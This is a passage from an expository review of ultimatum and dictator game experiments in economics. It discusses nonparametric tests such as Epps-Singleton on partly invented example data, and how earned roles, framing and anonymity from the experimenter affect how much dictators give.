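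The sex difference also gives a rough idea of how much the mix of participants can matter in a small experiment. If one group of 24 dictators had 16 women and another had 8, and they gave as the Spanish participants did, the average gifts would differ by a little over three percentage points. That could distort a comparison between two pies or two months, but it is much too small to explain the gap between proposers and dictators.

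Comparing the two experiments directly requires some care, because every participant in Spain played both dictator and recipient, with different partners, and was paid for only one of the roles, drawn at random. Each euro that a dictator gave away therefore cost them 50 cents on average, which could have raised the average gift somewhat above what it would have been under the Iowa rules. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also cite the suggestion that people who play both roles may feel more empathy for the recipient and less responsibility for the result. They did not try to measure these effects, since the rules were the same for women and men.

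Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also asked people for the main reason behind their choice. Seventy-nine percent said it was rationality, and the rest named an emotion. People who named a positive emotion, most often empathy, gave more than those who chose rationality, and people who named a negative one, usually greed, gave less. The researchers acknowledge that people may invent such reasons afterwards to fit what they did. But the answers fit badly with the idea that gifts are mostly mistakes. Many women also gave exactly half, and careless mistakes would be unlikely to produce an equal split so often.

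### The same people in both games

Forsythe and colleagues compared different people in the two games, so their results show that proposers offer more on average than dictators give, but not which individuals would change their behaviour. An average gap of 20 percentage points could mean that everybody offers 20 points more when the other player can refuse, which would suggest that almost everyone combines some fairness with some caution. It could also mean that half the players offer 40 points more and the other half do not change, which would suggest that there are two quite different kinds of people.

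Zíka, Alfonso and Flegr (2025), in *The Ultimatum–Dictator Offer Gap in the Lab*, had 212 people play both games for money, which let them subtract each person's dictator gift from the same person's ultimatum offer. Someone who offered a responder $5 and gave a recipient $2 would have a gap of $3. They suspected that a measure combining this gap with the size of the two offers would reveal more about a person's altruism than the dictator gift, which researchers commonly use to measure it.

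To check, they also gave participants a questionnaire about their own altruism and a task with a hidden die roll, in which people could cheat to benefit either themselves or a charity. The combined measure did better than the dictator gift, but neither had a significant association with altruism in the questionnaire or the task. This is disappointing for the dictator game, because if a gift expresses a general concern for other people, it should be related to other signs of that concern. However, Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues cite other studies in which dictator gifts were associated with donating to charity, returning money to others and being willing to help with a task. The evidence is mixed, and one experiment with 212 people is not enough to settle the question.

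Zíka and colleagues then found that the simple gap between the two offers was the strongest predictor of the questionnaire scores. The gap was also larger among people who took longer over their ultimatum offer, behaved more dishonestly, or held right-leaning economic views. If the gap measured only caution about rejection, there would be no obvious reason for it to predict altruism better than the gift does. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and a search through many relationships will usually turn up some by chance. Playing both games may also have affected the gap, since someone who has just offered half in one game may feel awkward about giving nothing in the next.

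## Statistical tests of replicability and of game theory

If two groups of 24 people play the same dictator game, their gifts will almost never match exactly, so Forsythe and colleagues needed a rule for deciding when a difference is too large to attribute to chance. They used the rule to compare the April group with the September group, and proposers with dictators.

The best-known rule is the t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. It considers only the two groups' averages and how spread out their values are. Suppose that in one group 12 dictators give $0 and 12 give $5, while in another 12 give $2 and 12 give $3. Both averages are $2.50, so a t-test finds no difference, even though the first group consists of selfish people and equal sharers and the second contains neither. The fairness hypothesis is about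 what share of people make each offer, so equal averages would not confirm it.

The t-test also works best when the data roughly follow a bell curve, especially in small groups. Offers don't follow one, because they come in whole dollars or simple fractions, cluster at zero and at half, and cannot be negative. With 24 people on each side, the t-test may still give roughly the right error rate, so I consider this the smaller problem. The bigger problem is that averages leave out most of what the experimenters wanted to know.

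Forsythe and colleagues therefore turned to nonparametric tests, which do not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. Hoffman and colleagues report that they compared the power of five such tests, meaning the probability that each test detects a real difference. Statisticians usually measure power by simulation. They draw many pairs of samples from two distributions they know are different and count how often the test detects the difference.

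### A comparison by hand

Bolton and colleagues report that the $10 dictators at Iowa gave an average of $2.33, with a median of $2.50 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the gifts varied, of $1.79. Five of the 24 dictators gave nothing and five gave half. If everyone gave whole dollars, only one set of gifts fits all these figures, so we can work out the individual gifts. The proposers in the table are invented, but they resemble the real ones in that about half offer an equal split and about four in five offer at least $4.

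| Offer | Dictators | Proposers (invented) | Dictators at or below this offer | Proposers at or below this offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| $1 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| $2 | 3 | 1 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| $3 | 7 | 3 | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| $4 | 0 | 7 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| $5 | 5 | 13 | 24 | 24 | 0 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses only the largest number in the last column, which here is 15 people out of 24, a gap of 0.625. For two groups of this size, a gap above about 0.39 (1.36 times the square root of 1/24 + 1/24) is significant at the 5 percent level, meaning that chance alone would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. Because the gap changes in steps of one person, the difference must be at least ten people to be significant. A difference of 15 or more would happen by chance about once in ten thousand comparisons.

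The test also separates the two groups with equal averages that the t-test could not tell apart. Twelve of the 24 people in the divided group gave $0 or $1, and nobody in the moderate group did, so the gap is 0.50. But the test uses only the largest gap, so it can miss two distributions that differ modestly at every offer. It is also weak at the extremes, where there is little room for a large gap because both running totals start near zero and end at 24.

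The 0.39 cutoff also assumes that offers can take any value, so that there are no ties. When everybody chooses from a few round numbers, there are fewer places where a large gap can appear, and the gap exceeds 0.39 by chance less often than it would without ties. Goerg and Kaiser (2009), in *Nonparametric testing of distributions*, conclude that the test can't be used on such data, which seems too strict. Ties make the test conservative, so a significant result is still valid, but the test will miss more real differences than it should.

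### Using all the gaps, or the ranks

The Cramér-von Mises test squares the gap at every offer, counts the square once for each person in either group who made that offer, and adds up the results. After scaling for group size, the total from the table is about 1.58, compared with a 5 percent threshold of about 0.46. Several moderate gaps can add up to a significant total even if none is large enough to be significant under Kolmogorov-Smirnov. But gaps at the extremes still tend to be small, so they contribute little.

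The Anderson-Darling test corrects for this by dividing each squared gap by *H* × (1 − *H*), where *H* is the share of all 48 people at or below that offer. This product is small near either end of the range of offers, so gaps there count for more. In the table, a gap of a given size counts about 2.7 times as much at $0 as at $3. That is useful for dictator games, where the number of people who give nothing matters a great deal. The usual thresholds for both tests also assume no ties.

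The Wilcoxon rank-sum test ignores the gaps and ranks all 48 offers from lowest to highest, then checks whether one group has more than its share of the high ranks. Equivalently, we can match every proposer with every dictator, which makes 576 pairs. The proposer's offer is higher in 425 of them, the dictator's gift is higher in 62, and the other 89 are ties. If the groups did not differ, each would be higher about equally often.

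This test is good at detecting a general shift upwards or downwards, but it fails on the groups with equal averages. Someone in the divided group gives more than someone in the moderate group in exactly half of the pairs and less in the other half, so the test detects no difference. It gives tied offers the average of the ranks they would have occupied and adjusts the expected variation accordingly. Bolton and colleagues still did not trust the standard approximation with so many ties, so they simulated the p-values, which are the probabilities of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both groups came from the same distribution. The simulated p-values tended to be higher, which means the approximation had tended to overstate the significance of differences.

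Simulation can fix the other tests too. We can write all 48 offers on cards, shuffle them, deal them into two piles of 24 and calculate the gap between the piles. After several thousand shuffles, the p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a gap at least as large as the real one. The shuffled piles contain the same round numbers as the original data, so ties no longer distort the result. *Exact Nonparametric Two-Sample Homogeneity Tests for Possibly Discrete Distributions* develops tests of this kind and shows how to keep the rate of false alarms exactly at the chosen level.

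### The Epps-Singleton test

The remaining test represents each offer as a point on the edge of a circle. An offer of $0 is at the starting point, and each extra dollar moves the point the same distance around. The direction of the points' average position from the centre depends on the typical offer, and its distance from the centre depends on how much people agree. The average is on the edge if everyone makes the same offer and moves inwards if offers vary.

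Mathematicians call these average positions, taken over all possible step sizes, the characteristic function of the data. As Epps and Singleton (1986), in *An omnibus test for the two-sample problem using the empirical characteristic function*, point out, its values are just averages of cosines and sines. Their test compares the two groups at two step sizes:

1. Find the range that contains the middle half of all 48 offers and divide its width by two. In the table the middle half runs from $2 to $5, so the result is $1.50.
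2. Divide 0.4 and 0.8 by that number to get the two step sizes, *t*₁ = 0.267 and *t*₂ = 0.533 radians per dollar (about 15 and 31 degrees).
3. For each offer *x*, calculate cos(*t*₁*x*), sin(*t*₁*x*), cos(*t*₂*x*) and sin(*t*₂*x*).
4. Average each of the four within each group, and subtract one group's averages from the other's. Call the list of four differences *d*.
5. Estimate how much these differences would vary by chance, and how far they tend to move together. With *S*₁ and *S*₂ as the covariance matrices of the four numbers within each group, and *N* = *n*₁ + *n*₂ as the total number of people, the estimate is Ω = (*N*/*n*₁)*S*₁ + (*N*/*n*₂)*S*₂.
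6. Calculate *W* = *N* × *d*′Ω⁻¹*d*, which grows as the differences become large compared with their chance variation.

At the smaller step size, the dictators' average position is (0.73, 0.52) and the proposers' is (0.39, 0.89). The proposers' point is further around the circle because they offer more, and closer to the edge because their offers vary less. At the larger step size, the points are (0.22, 0.58) and (−0.62, 0.66). Together these points give a *W* of roughly 37.

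In small groups *W* tends to come out too large. If both groups have fewer than 25 members, Epps and Singleton therefore multiply it by a correction factor:

*C* = 1 ÷ [1 + (*n*₁ + *n*₂)⁻⁰·⁴⁵ + 10.1 × (*n*₁⁻¹·⁷ + *n*₂⁻¹·⁷)]

They chose the numbers in this formula to fit the results of simulations. For two groups of 24, *C* is 0.79, which reduces *W* from about 37 to about 29. That is still above the 5 percent threshold of 9.49, from a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, so the invented proposers differ significantly from the real dictators by this test as well.

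The cutoff at 25, which software such as the SciPy programming library also applies, is a little awkward for the Iowa data because the $10 groups fall just below it. One more person in either group would switch the correction off and raise *W* by about a quarter, even if the offers hardly changed. This makes no difference to a result as clear as the one above, but it could decide a borderline case.

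### Why two of the tests did best

The Anderson-Darling and Epps-Singleton tests had the most power with ultimatum data, according to Hoffman and colleagues' account of the Iowa comparison. Both use information from the whole distribution, including the extremes, which probably explains much of their advantage. Epps-Singleton also handles ties, because it compares averages of cosines and sines, which are as meaningful for round numbers as for any others. Hoffman and colleagues used Epps-Singleton for their own comparisons.

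Goerg and Kaiser illustrate the difference between the tests with 20 people in Germany and 20 in China. Each received 10 experimental currency units and could send any whole number of them to an anonymous partner, who received double. Thirteen of the Germans sent between 2 and 5 units, but only five of the Chinese did; most of the others in China sent very little or a lot. The difference was not significant in the rank-sum test, with a p-value of 0.39. It would not have been significant in a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test either, since the largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.25 and groups of 20 need a gap of about 0.43. Epps-Singleton gave a p-value of 0.064, which Goerg and Kaiser call significant although it misses the usual 5 percent standard. The example therefore shows that Epps-Singleton is more sensitive, but does not quite establish a difference between the countries.

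The Epps-Singleton test is not always the best choice. Its two starting values, 0.4 and 0.8, performed best across 30 simulated comparisons using nine families of distributions, but other values might work better for other data. Goerg and Kaiser also report that the Anderson-Darling and Cramér-von Mises tests sometimes have more power. A significant result shows only that two distributions differ, so a researcher still has to look at the data to see how.

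Bolton and colleagues preferred to use two tests together. They checked for a general shift with a test equivalent to the rank-sum, and for any other difference with a chi-squared test, which compares how many people chose each amount. The chi-squared test covers many kinds of difference, so it is not very sensitive to any one of them. Their reanalysis of the Iowa and Arizona dictator games reached the same conclusions at the 5 percent level as the original researchers in every comparison but one, between two of the Arizona treatments. The main dictator results therefore do not depend much on the choice of test.

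### What replicated

Forsythe and colleagues called a game replicable if the distributions of offers did not differ significantly between runs of the same treatment. By that standard, both paid games replicated between April and September. The unpaid dictator game did too, as Bolton and colleagues note, but the unpaid ultimatum game did not.

One of the four comparisons failed. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in four independent tests is about 19 percent. The failure is therefore only modest evidence that imaginary money makes behaviour less stable, unless the unpaid ultimatum groups differed by far more than the threshold.

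The three successes need more caution. Finding no significant difference does not show that the groups are the same, because the test may have been too weak to detect a difference. If the 45 people who played the paid $5 dictator game were split about evenly between April and September, each month had only 22 or 23 players.

Some rough arithmetic shows how much groups of that size can miss. Take the 24 dictators who divided $10, whose gifts had a standard deviation of $1.79. Suppose another 24 people, whose gifts vary just as much, come from a population that gives $1 more on average. That is a big change when the average gift is only $2.33, yet a t-test would miss it about half the time. Detecting it 80 percent of the time would take about 50 people in each group. (The t-test has its faults here, but it makes the calculation easy, and the other tests face the same basic limit.)

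Researchers can do this calculation before an experiment to decide how many people to recruit, as Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues did for their study of women's and men's gifts. The calculation requires choosing the smallest difference worth detecting. Halving that difference roughly quadruples the number of people needed.

An equivalence test is better suited to showing that two groups behave alike. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, say $1, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the data rule out a true difference larger than that. This usually means checking that a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin. With 24 people in each group and as much variation as in the Iowa data, the interval extends about 87 cents on either side of the observed difference, so the two averages would have to be within 13 cents of each other to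 pass. With 100 people in each group, they could be up to 58 cents apart.

By this stricter standard, the Iowa experiment was too small to establish that behaviour was the same in April and September. It showed only that any change was too small for these tests to detect. Likewise, the p-value of 0.27 that Hoffman and colleagues got when they compared their own run of the Iowa ultimatum instructions with the original does not establish that behaviour was the same in both. The evidence for a gap between proposers and dictators is stronger, because the tests did find a difference there, and low power cannot explain that.

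### Three ways to test game theory

An experimenter who has a test for comparing distributions still has to decide what to compare. The simplest option is to compare offers with the exact prediction, which is $0 or $1 in the ultimatum game and $0 in the dictator game. An ordinary significance test is hardly needed for this comparison. The prediction is that every dictator gives nothing, so one deliberate gift refutes it as a claim about everybody.

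Dictators' mistakes can only raise gifts, since nobody can give less than zero. Even a tiny error rate would therefore make the average gift positive, which is a fair objection to testing whether it is exactly zero. But mistakes cannot reconcile the theory's prediction with the results at Iowa, where 19 of the 24 dictators who divided $10 gave something. Even if each dictator had a 50 percent chance of giving by mistake, 19 or more would give only about three times in a thousand.

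Game theory's exact prediction for the ultimatum game could fail because of players' motives or their reasoning. Andreoni and Blanchard (2002), in *Testing Subgame Perfection Apart From Fairness in Ultimatum Games*, tried to separate the two by turning the bargaining into a tournament designed so that concern for fairness could not affect play. They compared it with two control treatments to see how much of the usual behaviour remained.

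The fairness hypothesis requires a different comparison because it predicts that proposers and dictators will make the same offers. The significant difference at Iowa refuted that hypothesis, but not game theory, which allows for proposers who fear rejection. Matching offers would not have proved that people are fair, since people who gave money away mainly to avoid looking greedy to the experimenter might also make the same offers in both games. Offers could also appear to match because there were too few data to detect a difference. This matters for work such as *Social preferences across different populations*, a meta-analysis that tests the hypothesis in many countries using 96 observations of ultimatum games and 144 of dictator games.

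Another approach is to take responders as they are and check whether proposers make the offers that earn the most money. Suppose responders accept offers at the following invented rates:

| Offer | Proposer keeps if accepted | Acceptance rate | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $9 | 20% | $1.80 |
| $2 | $8 | 40% | $3.20 |
| $3 | $7 | 65% | $4.55 |
| $4 | $6 | 90% | $5.40 |
| $5 | $5 | 100% | $5.00 |

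An offer of $4 earns the proposer the most on average. The standard prediction, an offer of $1, earns a third as much. If most proposers offered $5, the experimenter could reject the claim that they knew these rates and maximized their average earnings. But that would not show that proposers are generous, because they might expect more rejections than really occur, or dislike risk. If a proposer values each amount at its square root, a standard way to represent dislike of risk, offering $5 is slightly better than offering $4 (2.24 against 2.20).

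In a version of the game framed as a sale, Hoffman and colleagues addressed the problem of beliefs by asking first movers what they expected the other player to do. But they asked after the first movers had chosen, so some may have given answers that justified their choice.

The calculation also needs accurate acceptance rates, which are hard to get from an ordinary ultimatum game. In the table, offering $4 earns more on average than offering $5 only if responders accept $4 more than 83 percent of the time. If seven people are offered $4 and six accept, the observed rate is 86 percent, but the true rate could easily be above or below 83 percent. Low offers are rarer still, and at Iowa nobody offered less than 20 percent of the money. An experimenter can get more data by asking every responder which offers they would accept before showing them the real one, as Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler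 did in 1986.

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, points to several experiments in which responders rejected low offers so often that proposers earned the most on average from an equal split, and less as their offers became less generous. Some proposers still made low offers after several rounds, which is hard to explain by either generosity or a wish to maximise average earnings. Rotemberg suggests that they may have enjoyed the gamble, though he acknowledges mixed evidence on whether people in experiments seek or avoid risk.

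### Measuring fairness and spite

None of these tests measures how many people are fair, selfish or willing to lose money to hurt someone else. Without that information, a theorist cannot work out what a well-informed proposer should offer. The Iowa group saw this as a basic obstacle to testing game theory and set out to remove it. According to Grantome, a database of research grants, the US National Science Foundation gave the University of Iowa $67,586 for the project, which ran from July 1990 to December 1992.

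The researchers planned to run more ultimatum and dictator games to see how much the results depended on experimental procedure. They complained that no two earlier studies had used the same procedures, and that nobody had seriously tried to replicate those studies. They then wanted to build an econometric model, meaning a statistical model based on economic theory, to estimate how attitudes to fairness and spite vary from person to person. Existing models assumed this distribution was known.

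The invented acceptance rates above show how such an estimate might begin. If each responder has a minimum acceptable offer, that minimum is $1 or less for 20 percent of responders, $2 for another 20 percent, $3 for 25 percent, $4 for 25 percent, and half the money for the remaining 10 percent. Dictators' gifts similarly show how generous people are when the other player has no power. A full model would combine the two and estimate what proposers expect responders to do, which neither set of data shows directly.

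The promised model does not seem to have appeared. The group circulated another version of its paper in 1991, during the grant, and published it in 1994. That paper tests whether fairness alone can explain offers, a test that requires no estimate of how fairness and spite are distributed.

Other economists later made their own estimates. Rotemberg reports that David Levine's 1998 model implies that 72 percent of people would give up more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and that 20 percent would give up more than 95 cents. Miguel Costa-Gomes and Klaus Zauner's 2001 estimate for players in the United States implies that people would pay 54 cents to make someone else lose a dollar. These figures are so high because responders reject offers. A responder who turns down $2 out of $10 gives up $2 to cost the proposer $8, or 25 cents for each dollar the proposer loses, and one who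 turns down $4 gives up 67 cents for each dollar.

Ramsay and Signorino (2009), in *A Statistical Model of the Ultimatum Game*, took a more general approach. Their method assumes that each player privately knows how much they value the possible outcomes, and that both respond sensibly to their uncertainty about the other. The method estimates how measurable characteristics of the players or the situation affect offers and rejections. They used simulated data to compare its conclusions with those of ordinary regression, which ignores the strategic side of the game. The method addresses part of the Iowa group's problem, but a general estimate of what players value does not by itself separate fairness from spite.

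Rotemberg doubts that the high estimates of spite describe people outside the game. He argues that vandalism would be far more common if most people would pay that much to harm strangers. He also cites experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which 73 percent of participants gave up 100 units of money so that someone else could gain 400, and almost nobody made a significant sacrifice to hurt another person. It is probably a mistake to treat a rejection as evidence of a general wish to do harm, since someone who gives up $2 to punish a stingy proposer may have no wish to hurt a stranger who has done nothing to them.

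## The Arizona experiments: earned roles and hidden choices

An estimate of how fair or spiteful people are is useful only if those attitudes stay roughly the same from one experiment to the next. Elizabeth Hoffman, an economist, and Matthew Spitzer, a law professor, had already found evidence that they may not. In a 1982 experiment, two people sat face to face and bargained over $14. Hoffman and Spitzer chose one of them at random as the "controller", who would get $12 if the two could not agree. A controller who wanted only money had no reason to settle for less than $12. All 12 pairs split the money equally, so every controller took $7 and gave up at least $5.

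Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, then had each pair play Nim, a short game of strategy, to decide who became the controller. The instructions also stressed that the winner had earned the right to the role. This time only 4 of 22 pairs split the money equally, and controllers took $12.52 on average.

The contrast is far too large to be due to chance. If the first group had split equally because they valued equality for its own sake, a game of Nim should not have made so much difference. The controllers seem instead to have considered whether they deserved their advantage, and being chosen at random gave them no reason to think they did.

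Hoffman then joined the economists Kevin McCabe, Keith Shachat and Vernon Smith to see whether the same was true of ultimatum and dictator games. They suspected that the random roles and the talk of shared money in earlier experiments might themselves produce fair offers. They circulated their results in 1991 and published them in 1994.

Hoffman and colleagues also worried that the experimenter knew exactly what each dictator had kept. They thought that even dictators who didn't care about the recipient might give money away to be invited back, to get into better experiments later, or just to avoid looking greedy.

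### Winning the role in a quiz

In the quiz treatments, the 12 people in each session answered ten questions on current events and earned 25 cents for each correct answer. The top six became first movers, with ties going to whoever finished faster. The experimenters then paired the person ranked first with the one ranked seventh, the second with the eighth, and so on. The instructions said that the winners had "earned the right" to their role.

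The other change was to describe the game as a sale. A seller chose a price, and a buyer chose whether to buy. At a price of $8, the seller got $8 and the buyer $2; if the buyer refused, both got nothing. This is a $10 ultimatum game in different words. Hoffman and colleagues thought a market setting might make it seem more legitimate for the seller to ask for a large share.

Their starting point was the rerun of the Iowa ultimatum game with random roles (p = 0.27 for the difference from Iowa). Both the quiz and the sale lowered offers, and Epps-Singleton tests gave these p-values:

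| Change in the ultimatum game | What stayed the same | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random role to quiz | "Divide $10" wording | 0.04 |
| Random role to quiz | Sale wording | 0.21 |
| "Divide $10" to sale | Random role | 0.03 |
| "Divide $10" to sale | Quiz | 0.22 |
| Both changes together | | 0.00 (rounded) |

With the quiz and the sale together, fewer than 45 percent of proposers offered at least $4, compared with more than 85 percent in the rerun.

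Each change had a significant effect only when the experimenters made it without the other. The quiz may still matter just as much when the game is a sale, because effects of the same size could easily produce a p-value of 0.04 in one small experiment and 0.21 in another. The evidence that the two changes together lowered offers is much stronger than the evidence that either one did so alone.

Offers may have fallen because quiz winners felt entitled to more, or because they expected responders to accept less from someone who had earned the role. To separate these explanations, Hoffman and colleagues also ran the sale as a dictator game, in which the buyer had to pay whatever price the seller chose. According to Bolton and colleagues, randomly chosen sellers gave an average of $2.67 and quiz winners gave $1.25, a significant difference (p = 0.01). Only one of the 24 quiz winners gave $4,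 and none gave $5. Since buyers could not refuse, the quiz must have changed something other than the fear of rejection.

The sale wording did not lower dictators' offers as it had lowered offers in the ultimatum game. Dictators gave $2.67 on average, slightly more than the $2.33 at Iowa, even though the wording there described the money as shared. The sale wording may have lowered ultimatum offers mainly because sellers expected buyers to accept a posted price. Bolton and colleagues suggest another reason it did not make dictators meaner. A seller who can force someone to buy at any price resembles a monopolist, and surveys show that many people think it unfair for a firm to exploit such power.

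### Merit or an equal chance?

Dictators who win their role in a quiz might feel entitled to the money because everyone had the same opportunity to win, or because they performed better. *Justice and Fairness in the Dictator Game* (Schurter and Wilson, 2009) separated these two explanations in an experiment at George Mason University, where dictators divided $16 after getting the role in one of four ways.

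| How the dictator got the role | Average gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced (a computer chose at random) | 35% | $6.00 |
| Guessing whether a die would land odd or even | 34% | $6.50 |
| Quiz about the university | 24% | $3.50 |
| Seniority, measured by course credits | 18% | $2.00 |

Merit seems to matter more than an equal chance to win the role of dictator. Dictators chosen by seniority gave significantly less than those who had won the die roll (p = 0.008), even though seniority did not give everyone an equal chance. One graduate student complained about getting nothing from an undergraduate, since graduate students cannot build up nearly as many credits. Quiz winners also gave less than die-roll winners, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.047 in a one-tailed test, which checks for a difference in only one direction).

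The experiment also bears on the suspicion that lotteries encourage fairness. Gifts were almost the same whether the experimenter announced a die roll or said nothing about how the roles were chosen. But as Schurter and Wilson point out, people who are told nothing may assume that the method was fair.

### Hiding the choice from the experimenter

The quiz had a weakness that Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged. By telling winners that they had earned their role, the experimenters might have hinted that they wanted winners to keep more. The solution was a dictator game in which the experimenter could not know what anyone had done. It worked as follows:

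1. Fifteen people went to room A and 14 to room B, each with a $5 show-up fee. One person in room A volunteered to be the monitor for an extra $10.
2. The monitor called the other 14 people in room A to the back one at a time and handed each an unmarked envelope. Twelve of the envelopes held ten $1 bills and ten blank slips of paper. The other two held 20 blank slips and no money.
3. Each person opened the envelope inside a large cardboard box, where nobody else could see, and left exactly ten pieces of paper in it. To give $2, for example, a dictator left two bills and eight slips and pocketed the rest. Anyone who had found only slips left ten of them.
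4. The person sealed the envelope, dropped it into a return box and could then leave.
5. The monitor took the box to room B, opened an envelope for each person there, noted the contents without recording a name, and handed them over.

All the returned envelopes felt alike because each held ten pieces of paper. The two envelopes without money kept the experimenters from knowing what each dictator had done even if every dictator kept everything, because an envelope full of blank slips might have come from someone who never had any money to give.

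Hoffman and colleagues ran three sessions, with 36 dictators in all. About two thirds gave nothing, and 84 percent gave $1 at most. Two gave half, and one gave $9, which Hoffman and colleagues called "enigmatic". One of the two examples in the instructions was to put $9 and one slip in the envelope, so that dictator may have followed the example or confused the money to give with the money to keep.

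Gifts were significantly lower than in every other treatment, including Iowa's, except the sale game with quiz winners (p = 0.09). That exception casts some doubt on the idea that people give mainly because somebody is watching, since the experimenter could see everything the quiz winners did. Perhaps the quiz gave them a good enough excuse not to worry about looking greedy.

The published article adds a second double-blind treatment that is not in the 1991 draft. It had 41 dictators, no paid monitor and no envelopes without money. The average gift was $1.05, compared with $0.92 in the first double-blind treatment, and the two distributions of gifts did not differ significantly. The article is also more cautious than the draft, changing the conclusion that concern for others has "an overwhelming social, what-do-others-know, component" to say that it "may have" one.

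The caution was justified because the double-blind games differed from the others in more than secrecy. Dictators handled real banknotes instead of filling in a form, and read instructions about envelopes instead of prices or shared money. The show-up fee was $5 instead of $3, so a recipient who got nothing from the dictator still went home with $2 more.

Hoffman, McCabe and Smith tried to separate some of these changes in 1996. EconPort's *Social Distance and Other-Regarding Behaviors in Dictator Games* describes two new treatments. The first was the same as the second double-blind game, except that the experimenters opened each dictator's envelope at their desk and recorded who had given what. In the other, dictators wrote their decision on a form and collected their money directly from the experimenter. The researchers predicted that gifts would rise as dictators became less isolated,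 and they rose in that order. But most differences between individual treatments were not significant, so the experiment is stronger evidence for an effect of isolation as a whole than for a separate effect of being seen.

### Approval as a reason to give

Hoffman and colleagues concluded that people share partly in return for others' good opinion. If so, truly anonymous gifts should be rare, and they noted that churches pass the collection plate in public. They also quoted the diary of Diamond Jenness, an ethnologist who joined an Arctic expedition in 1913. Jenness saw fox skins worth about a year's earnings hanging outside an empty cabin. Nobody would steal them, because the population was so small that a thief had little chance of going undetected.

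The story shows why people might behave well when others can identify them, but about a third of the double-blind dictators gave something even though nobody could identify them. Koch and Normann (2005), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether such gifts depended on what recipients would think. They compared an ordinary double-blind game with one in which recipients did not know they were part of an experiment. Gifts were about the same in both. So at least some people seem to give without expecting anyone's approval, although they may still be following habits they learned where approval mattered.

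### The reply from Penn State

Bolton and colleagues doubted that secrecy caused the low gifts. In 1993, they ran dictator games at Penn State with nearly the same wording throughout, describing a "game" in which Player A chose how to divide $10 with Player B. In the basic version, the experimenter paid each dictator and so knew each one's choice. Even so, about 56 percent of the 27 dictators gave nothing, and only four gave half.

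They then hid the choices. Dictators put the money they wanted to give into identical unmarked boxes, which the recipients later opened in front of the experimenter. Gifts did not fall and, if anything, were slightly higher (one-tailed p = 0.77). But most dictators had already given nothing when the experimenter could see their choices, so gifts had less room to fall than they would have had at Iowa.

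Bolton and colleagues then compared all the $10 dictator games:

| Dictator game | Dictators | Could the experimenter see? | Average gift | Median gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 24 | Yes | $2.33 | $2.50 |
| Arizona, sale, random role | 24 | Yes | $2.67 | $3.00 |
| Arizona, sale, quiz | 24 | Yes | $1.25 | $1.00 |
| Arizona, first double blind | 36 | No | $0.92 | $0.00 |
| Arizona, second double blind | 41 | No | $1.05 | $0.00 |
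| Penn State, four treatments combined | 110 | In three of the four | $1.35 | $1.00 |

Gifts were high in the first two games and low in the rest. Observation by the experimenter does not explain this pattern, because the quiz winners and most of the Penn State dictators gave little even when the experimenter could see their choices. Bolton and colleagues thought the pattern came from how the games were described. Talk of shared money or of a sale may create a sense of obligation that talk of a game or an envelope does not.

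This explanation fits the table, but it came after the results. Bolton and colleagues admitted that it was unclear what the descriptions in each group had in common, so it would be hard to predict how dictators would respond to a new description. The comparison also cannot rule out that Penn State students were already less generous than Iowa students.

### What dictators seem to decide

The Penn State experiment also included a treatment in which each dictator played ten $1 games, each with a different recipient, instead of one $10 game. Total gifts were about the same. Bolton and colleagues concluded that dictators decide how much to keep from the whole session, not game by game.

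The dictators were much less careful about who got the rest. Of the 25 who played ten games with a full range of choices, 13 gave different amounts to different recipients, usually in no obvious pattern. Someone giving out of concern for each recipient would have little reason to do this, since the recipients were all anonymous strangers.

Another treatment allowed dictators to give only $5 or nothing, and 93 percent gave nothing. Those who would have preferred to give $1 to $4 seem to have rounded down to zero. Bolton and colleagues named this the "I'm-no-saint" effect. In a further treatment the only options were $4 and $5, and the share who gave $5 did not rise significantly, although giving $5 now cost only a dollar more than giving $4.

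By contrast, about three quarters of the students in Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler's 1986 experiment chose the equal split. The students' low odds of being paid may explain much of the difference.

From these results, Bolton and colleagues proposed that dictators first settle on a fair share for themselves. This share is at least half, but it depends on how they got the role and how the experimenter describes the game. They keep that share, or more if they have to choose between more and less than it, and give away the rest without much thought. The proposal fits the quiz results well, because a dictator who has earned the role can claim a larger share without feeling unfair. But it does not specify how large that share will be in a given setting.

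### Later tests of observation

Barmettler, Fehr and Zehnder (2011), in *Big Experimenter Is Watching You!*, returned to the question of whether anonymity from the experimenter changes how people behave. If people are generous only to impress the experimenter, many experiments overestimate how much people care about each other. The study found no significant effect of anonymity in any of its games.

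Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the Arizona envelope procedure since 2020, but two recent studies test closely related ideas. *No effect of 'watching eyes'* (2021) compared dictators whose choices were public, dictators who saw a picture of eyes, and a control group. Gifts did not differ significantly between the groups (355 participants, p = 0.36). The result for public choices is more relevant here because those dictators had a real reputation to protect.

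*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2026) tested whether dictators choose what they think the experimenter wants. It repeated a dictator game in which an earlier study had found this effect. The researchers told some participants that they expected larger gifts, told others that they expected smaller ones, and told a control group nothing about their expectations. They found no evidence that participants adjusted their choices to match. This makes it less likely that a subtle hint explains the Arizona quiz results, although online participants may care less about pleasing an experimenter than students in a laboratory do.

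### Dividing money one has earned

Arizona's quiz winners had earned their role, but the $10 still came from the experimenter. In *Hardnose the Dictator*, Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002) had dictators divide money they had earned. These dictators gave less than those in earlier studies, and when their choices were also completely anonymous, 95 percent gave nothing, as game theory predicts. In the earlier anonymous games, about 40 percent of dictators had shared something. Buchanan (2017), in *Smile, Dictator, You're on Camera*, reports that 97 percent gave nothing when the stakes were also high.

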